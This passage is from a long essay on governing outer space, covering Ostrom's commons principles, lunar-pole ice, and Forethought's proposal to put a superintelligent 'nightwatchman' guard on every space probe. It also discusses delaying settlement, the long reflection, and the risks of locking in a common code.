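A fine of a few pennies works when the offender has to face the same people next week. Settlers within one solar system could still shame, fine and finally expel one another, but punishing someone near a distant star would require an enforcer already there. Expulsion would also do little to stop an AI system that could return as a new copy.

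Even in a village, small penalties are also inadequate when one violation could cause irreversible harm. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, a single farmer who broke a dike to take water could have ruined many others. Instead of relying on fines, all the men patrolled the dikes every night, watching one another, until the danger had passed. A settler who launches weapons or seizes an undefended star is more like that farmer than a herder who grazes one cow too many, because nobody can undo the damage afterwards.

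### Groups within groups

For larger resources, Ostrom proposed that small groups run their own affairs and join together to manage what they share. Each Valencian canal has its own officials and rules, and the seven syndics meet to decide what to do when the whole river is low. Cox and colleagues did not test the principles on very large systems, but they thought it plausible that some would still apply there, such as inexpensive ways of settling disputes and a fair match between what users contribute and what they receive.

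Ostrom was cautious about the largest resources. According to *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (2000), the Carnegie Endowment's account of a talk she gave, she counted outer space among the traditional global commons, along with the oceans, Antarctica and the atmosphere. *Revisiting the Commons*, which she wrote with Burger and three others, lists resources that depend on international cooperation among the most difficult to manage. It also suggests that a variety of institutions might matter as much as a variety of species.

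Ostrom (2010) questioned the assumption that a global problem like climate change needs one global authority. In *Nested Externalities and Polycentric Institutions*, a chapter published after her death, Ostrom (2016) points to the small steps that many public and private groups were already taking. She warned in 2009 that everyone would be in deep trouble if they waited for "the big guys", Ensia reports.

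Small steps work best when they also bring a local benefit. A city that cuts its traffic gets cleaner air whatever other cities do, but a country that refrains from claiming stars gains nothing by acting alone and leaves more for its rivals. Ostrom's advice not to wait therefore applies less well to a race for territory than to cutting emissions.

Higher authorities can also make things worse. When Canada began to license fishing on its Atlantic coast in the 1970s, people feared that it would later limit the number of fishers, so they took out licences they did not need. In Newfoundland the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although only about 11,000 people were fishing. A government that announced a future division of galaxies could expect a similar rush to register.

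### A commons on the Moon

*Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, a 2026 conference paper by the philosopher Camille Ternier, applies the idea to resources that people might start to extract within about fifty years, such as metals in asteroids and ice at the Moon's poles. Ternier favours rules like those for the deep seabed over a proposal by another philosopher, James Schwartz, to give states mining rights that they could transfer to one another. His model is the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that coordinates use of the orbit in which satellites stay above one point on the equator. Ternier worries that Schwartz's proposal would strengthen national claims to resources that she thinks belong to everybody.

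Her title deliberately echoes Ostrom's, but the International Seabed Authority has little in common with Törbel, because governments make its rules and the companies that would mine the seabed have no vote. The satellite orbit is closer to Ostrom's cases. It has a limited number of users, who can all see each other's positions, and an operator who interferes with a neighbour's signal can expect interference with its own.

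Martinez and Johnson deny that space is a global commons, but they observe that only one spacecraft can occupy a given place in orbit or on the Moon. Since no state may exclude the others, orbits and the lunar surface meet economists' definition of common-pool resources. Ostrom's approach requires only that a resource meet this definition, because users can agree on rules for a place without anyone declaring that humanity owns it. Martinez and Johnson would prefer that states develop a shared understanding of responsible behaviour.

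The lunar poles would be a reasonable place to try this kind of governance. Only a handful of countries and companies will work there in the next few decades. They will be able to watch one another, and each will need the others to keep their dust and landing craft away from its equipment. They could agree on how much ice anybody may take in a year, and let a panel of operators settle disputes.

The difficulty, shown in the first row of the table, is that the Outer Space Treaty does not let the first operators at the poles turn anyone away, whereas Törbel's villagers could refuse a stranger the use of their meadow. The operators would have to offer newcomers terms good enough to persuade them to join. A newcomer who refused could take as much ice as it liked, and the others would soon have little reason to limit their own use.

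## Rules that must bind everyone: the proposal for a guard on every space probe

Dividing the galaxies among owners does not settle some decisions about space, because those decisions have a single outcome for everybody. Operators at the lunar poles who failed to agree would waste some ice. Settlers in other galaxies could do far more harm, and their neighbours might not find out for millions of years.

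### What makes a choice indivisible

Two flatmates can paint their bedrooms different colours, and neither has to care about the other's choice. If one hates the smell of the other's paint, she can offer to do the washing-up in return for a different brand. But the flat has only one front door, and if either of them leaves it unlocked at night, it is unlocked for both, however they divide the rooms.

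Suppose owner 1 does *a*₁ with her galaxy, owner 2 does *a*₂, and so on up to owner *n*. Separate ownership works well if the whole outcome is the list (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ) and each owner cares only about her own entry. It can also work if she cares about other owners' entries, as long as she can make deals about them. It fails if the outcome includes a feature that is the same for everybody, such as the date when the race for the stars begins. The choice of such a feature is indivisible, unlike the funding of a public good, to which each owner can contribute a different amount.

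When a choice is indivisible, leaving it to individual owners still settles it for everyone. If owners may leave when they like, the race begins on the earliest date anyone picks, and if they may run whatever experiments they like, the most reckless owner sets the level of danger for everyone else.

### Why punishment comes too late

Countries usually deal with a reckless minority by punishing offenders. In its nightwatchman proposal of August 2026, Forethought argues that this cannot work between galaxies. Empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a ship needed to sail from England to Australia. A message to Andromeda would take ten million times as long.

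Even if attacking were so hard that every settlement could defend itself, Forethought thinks one settlement could still harm all the others in three ways. It could grab unclaimed stars as fast as possible, forcing everyone else to race. It might find a way to destroy everything, such as vacuum decay. Or it could create suffering minds in numbers far beyond anything in history, and its defences would keep anyone from stopping it.

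Each of these may be very unlikely in any one place. But suppose there are ten billion settlements, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is about one in 22,000. This reasoning works less well for vacuum decay, because if physics rules it out, no number of settlements can cause it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with the most advanced possible technology could trigger it deliberately.

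Distance also makes agreements hard to enforce. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to produce hedonium, matter arranged to create as much pleasure as possible, because Andy in Andromeda values it. In return, Andy promises to run copies of Earl. Earl could see how much energy Andy was using but not what he was using it for. By the time proof of cheating reached Earl, he would have kept his side of the deal for two million years.

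### What each guard would do

Forethought's remedy develops an idea that the AI Futures Project mentions in passing. Every probe that could found a dangerous settlement would carry a superintelligent guard, called a "nightwatchman" after Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people, property and contracts.

The guard would always be stronger than anyone in the settlement, so it would have to watch large factories and any new AI that might challenge it. It would let no probe leave without a copy of the guard on board. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's stars, wasting resources in a race, building anything that could destroy the universe, or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. The settlers would govern themselves in everything else. Earl and Andy could also ask their guards to make sure both kept their bargain.

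The guards would have to be extremely reliable. To keep the chance of even one failure below 1%, each of ten billion guards could have at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs that the software matches its specification could make them this reliable. It would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only their narrow code, since a system that can find hidden weapons can also find political dissidents.

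Some rules are easier for a guard to enforce than others. A guard can measure how fast a probe is moving, but to enforce the ban on suffering, it has to judge whether a mind is in pain. A proof can show that the software follows a written definition of pain, but not that the definition is right.

### When to leave and how fast to go

The plan aims only to protect owners from one another, but it depends on decisions that owners cannot make separately, such as when probes may leave. The guards have to be on board from the first dangerous launch, because a probe without one might outrun or overpower any guard sent after it. Slow probes, and probes that cannot copy themselves, could leave earlier. Nobody yet knows where to draw the line between these probes and dangerous ones, and every country and company able to launch would have to accept the same line.

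A limit on how fast settlers may travel would also have to bind everyone. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who build a colony at one star and then send ships on to the next. If nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, settlers who move on at the highest speed they can sustain will eventually occupy the frontier, because anyone who stops to build something better falls behind.

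Suppose two owners each send a probe to Andromeda at 99% of the speed of light. One of them could send hers at 99.9% instead, so that it arrives about 23,000 years earlier and claims the galaxy for her. The faster probe would carry about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy. If both owners do this, the probes arrive together again and the owners have wasted the extra energy.

The waste might be small, however. The Sun gives off enough energy in about five millionths of a second to bring a one-tonne probe to that speed, though stopping the probe would take more. Racers would use up a large part of a star only if they launched enormous numbers of probes or very heavy ones. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also points out that Hanson's settlers make many short journeys, which gives competition many generations to favour the fastest. Settlers who went straight to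 distant galaxies would go through only a few generations.

Even a race that used few resources could have a very unequal result. *Space races* concludes that if two groups can see each other's preparations, the one with more resources takes everything. A limit on racing would have to cover everybody, since one that bound only half the owners would let the other half take the galaxies.

### What to ban, and who may change the list

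The universal bans would be negotiated, and the stronger parties could demand exceptions. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guard for Earth. Under that proposal, the guard would ideally prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but an exception might be needed to get China to agree. A government leading the race to space could likewise ask for an exemption covering its own galaxies.

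Forethought suggests that everybody could vote on new bans, which the guards in every star system would then adopt. The expansion of the universe would exclude most settlers from these votes. A ship that leaves today at almost the speed of light can reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Settlers who went more than half that far could never get a message back to Earth. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, only about an eighth of the reachable galaxies are within half the maximum distance. To send a vote home and then learn the result, settlers would have to be within a third of the maximum distance, where only about 4% of the reachable galaxies are.

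Settlers farther away could vote before they left, or vote by region and let the regional codes diverge. Forethought doubts that the guards will need many updates, because scientists will probably know which dangers are physically possible before anyone leaves. That is reasonable to expect of physics, but people may keep changing their minds about which treatment of others is wrong.

The guards might also collect taxes for public goods, since Forethought's model of billions of owners suggests that owners would not fund these goods voluntarily. Taxes could be enforced more loosely, because a few evaders would not destroy the universe. But people would still have to agree on whether everybody owes the tax and who decides how to spend it.

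### Who counts

Before anybody can own a galaxy or vote on the code, people have to decide who qualifies. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, asks whether future generations, past generations and digital people should receive shares, and says he has no good answers. If a hundred billion digital people received shares alongside eight billion humans, each equal share would fall from about two and a half Milky Ways' worth of matter to less than a fifth of one.

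Giving digital people votes would raise the problem of copied voters. But MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so denying them votes would leave most of the universe's inhabitants with no say in its laws. Owners cannot each decide the status of digital people in their own galaxies, because an owner who could declare the minds on her computers mere software could enslave them without breaking the ban on slavery.

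The guards would be superintelligent minds working without pay for billions of years, so somebody would also have to decide whether the ban on slavery covers them.

### Waiting before anyone leaves

MacAskill wants to delay most of these decisions. He suggests restricting claims to resources in space, through anything from informal norms to a requirement for international approval or an outright ban. These restrictions might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New treaties could also ban travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly any officials expect the journey soon. Once people realise that settlement is near, there may be only a few years before the first ships leave.

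Waiting to settle space is also a choice that can't be divided among owners, and it becomes harder to agree on after people have left. 80,000 Hours warns that if groups rush to settle space separately, it could be much harder to get all of humanity to agree on anything, such as banning a powerful weapon.

A delay would put only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The limit of how far probes can travel, now 16.5 billion light-years, moves closer by about one light-year a year, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about one part in 5.5 billion. Waiting 200 years would lose less than one part in 25 million, and waiting a million years would lose about 0.02%.

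Some philosophers have proposed a much longer wait, called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what is really valuable before doing anything irreversible. The suggested lengths collected in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) run from "centuries (or more)" (the philosopher Toby Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill). The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, and gives whether to attempt to settle the stars as an example of a decision that might justify the wait.

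### Whether a pause would be illiberal

Goldstein and Salib object that free societies grow, and growth changes them radically. At only 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. People could spend those two centuries calmly preparing for radical change only if they first prevented even modest growth. Goldstein and Salib ask whether this would mean banning AI development and space settlement.

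The objection is strong against stopping growth altogether, but much weaker against a ban on leaving the solar system. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If energy use also grew 370-fold, it would equal about 4% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Some industry would probably have to move into orbit to avoid overheating the planet, but humanity would not need another star's energy. If energy use grew 3% a year, the Sun's total output would meet demand for about a thousand years. If it doubled every year, as it might after AGI, the Sun would meet demand for only 44 years. So a pause of a few decades on leaving the solar system need not stop growth, but a pause of several thousand years almost certainly would.

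A pause may not need to last that long. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggests that superintelligent systems could do so much thinking that people would need little calendar time to reflect. Goldstein and Salib anticipate this reply and object that an AI might fit millions of years of human thought into an hour and reach conclusions that most people reject. Forcing those conclusions on people would be illiberal, and if the AI could only argue its case, it might persuade almost nobody. That would be disappointing, but people would still have heard the arguments before the first probes left.

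Goldstein and Salib also say that liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries, through debate, elections and trade. This is true, but voters could not correct a launch that turned out to be a mistake.

### A pause that never ends

Hanson makes a different objection, which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes at length. Ordinary life is full of changes that nobody can practically reverse, because millions of small choices move together. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and come to think it right. A small group could keep the pause going forever if ending it required a broad consensus.

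In the discussion, a commenter replied that most of human history was static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, so people are well suited to living that way. This makes a pause sound more bearable, but it also makes Hanson's fear more plausible, since people who are comfortable in a static world may never want to leave it. Hanson conceded that society might slow change in a few areas for limited times, and MacAskill's proposal to delay settlement fits that description fairly well.

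The forum article *Long reflection* raises the further problem that humanity may be unable to make itself safe without first making large, irreversible decisions about global government and space, the same decisions it meant to reflect on. A treaty strong enough to stop every launch would be one of those decisions.

To address the risk of permanence, MacAskill proposes giving new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the consortium. With an expiry date, a small group could not extend a pause by refusing to end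 it. But countries might spend the pause trying to be the strongest when it ended, as the United States and China might under a twenty-year deal.

In a comment on Forethought's forum post, a reader of the nightwatchman proposal suggested that people should experiment as well as think. Everyone's resources would grow tenfold, and people would see what went wrong before the next tenfold increase, all before anyone left the solar system. Measured by energy, humanity could take about thirteen such steps before it used the Sun's entire output. *AI 2040*'s staged release of galaxies also leaves room to learn, but under the reader's plan people would still be close enough to one another to act on what they learned.

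### Aiming for a good position

MacAskill now prefers viatopia, a broader goal than the long reflection. A viatopia is a society on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but can see that a good education will help. Such a society might have abundant wealth, little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time. It would also keep many futures possible, which one owner cannot do alone if her neighbours are closing them off.

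Forethought defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib worry about this threshold and imagine a well-meaning group that seizes power and has a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. A liberal society would be certain to achieve 45%. If failure is worth nothing, seizing power achieves only 10% on average, yet it is the only plan that could reach the threshold. This example shows that the threshold would be a bad rule for choosing between plans. It doesn't count against the idea of aiming for a good position, since someone comparing the two plans by their average results would choose the liberal one.

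Forethought counts Nozick's framework of voluntary communities as one possible viatopia. A future divided among separate owners could be another, if the owners and the people living in their galaxies could still change course.

### A short list and then freedom

A defender of the property framing can accept all this and reply that people need only agree once on a few fixed common rules, install the guards, and leave each owner free within those rules. Philosophers call such rules side-constraints, which are limits on what people may do in pursuit of any aim.

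Goldstein and Salib argue that harms to one's neighbours almost never reach everyone everywhere. A car crash hurts people nearby, and the effects that do reach everyone, such as scientific discoveries, are mostly good. If so, people would have few indivisible choices to make, and separate owners could decide nearly everything that happens inside their galaxies. Forethought describes its proposal as perhaps close to the minimum needed to prevent catastrophe. The proposal would leave people much more freedom than a universe in which one wise AI made every important decision.

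This is a good reason to keep the list short, but the owners would still have to write it together, including the rules about titles and sales that any division needs. Somebody would also have to interpret the list when settlers did something the owners had not foreseen.

Goldstein and Salib might reject the guards. They note that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they doubt that people who disagree about values would choose to create one that did. Each guard would have uncontested military dominance over its own star system. It would not impose a way of life, but the inhabitants could never overrule it by themselves.

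### Making one mistake everywhere

Forethought accepts that its proposal would lock in whatever code the guards began with. A code that covered too much and was hard to change could prevent moral progress, while dangerous people could get around or rewrite one that covered too little or was easy to change. The guards would also have to watch every large industrial site, which some people would regard as a serious loss of freedom.

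If all the guards share one design, a flaw in it could also do harm everywhere at once. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that all the guards fail. With ten designs, each used in a tenth of the settlements, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%, but usually only a tenth of the settlements would lose their guards. Several designs are probably better for preventing theft or cruelty, because they limit the damage. A single design is safer against vacuum decay, since one unguarded region could destroy all the others.

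Forethought suggests that the guards could eventually switch themselves off. After perhaps 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried most galaxies so far apart that nothing can pass between them, and a disaster in one could no longer reach the rest. But small stars shine for trillions of years, so most lives might come after the guards had switched off, and those people would have no protection from cruelty in their own galaxies.

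American history shows what an error in a common code can do. The Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and even an amendment could not change that sooner. A ban took effect on the first day it was allowed. Another clause required people who escaped from slavery to be returned to their owners, even from states that had abolished it. That clause had no end date and lost its force only when slavery was abolished in 1865, after a civil war. Undefeatable guards with orders to protect property as the law of 1787 defined it would have kept returning people who escaped.

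A ban on destroying the universe can safely be permanent, because hardly anyone will ever regret it. People could come to regret the rules about who is a person and what people may own, as they did the clause on escaped slaves, so there is a strong case for making those rules expire unless people renew them. But in a galaxy that can no longer exchange messages with the others, only the people living there could renew the rules, and the strongest owner might prefer to let them lapse.
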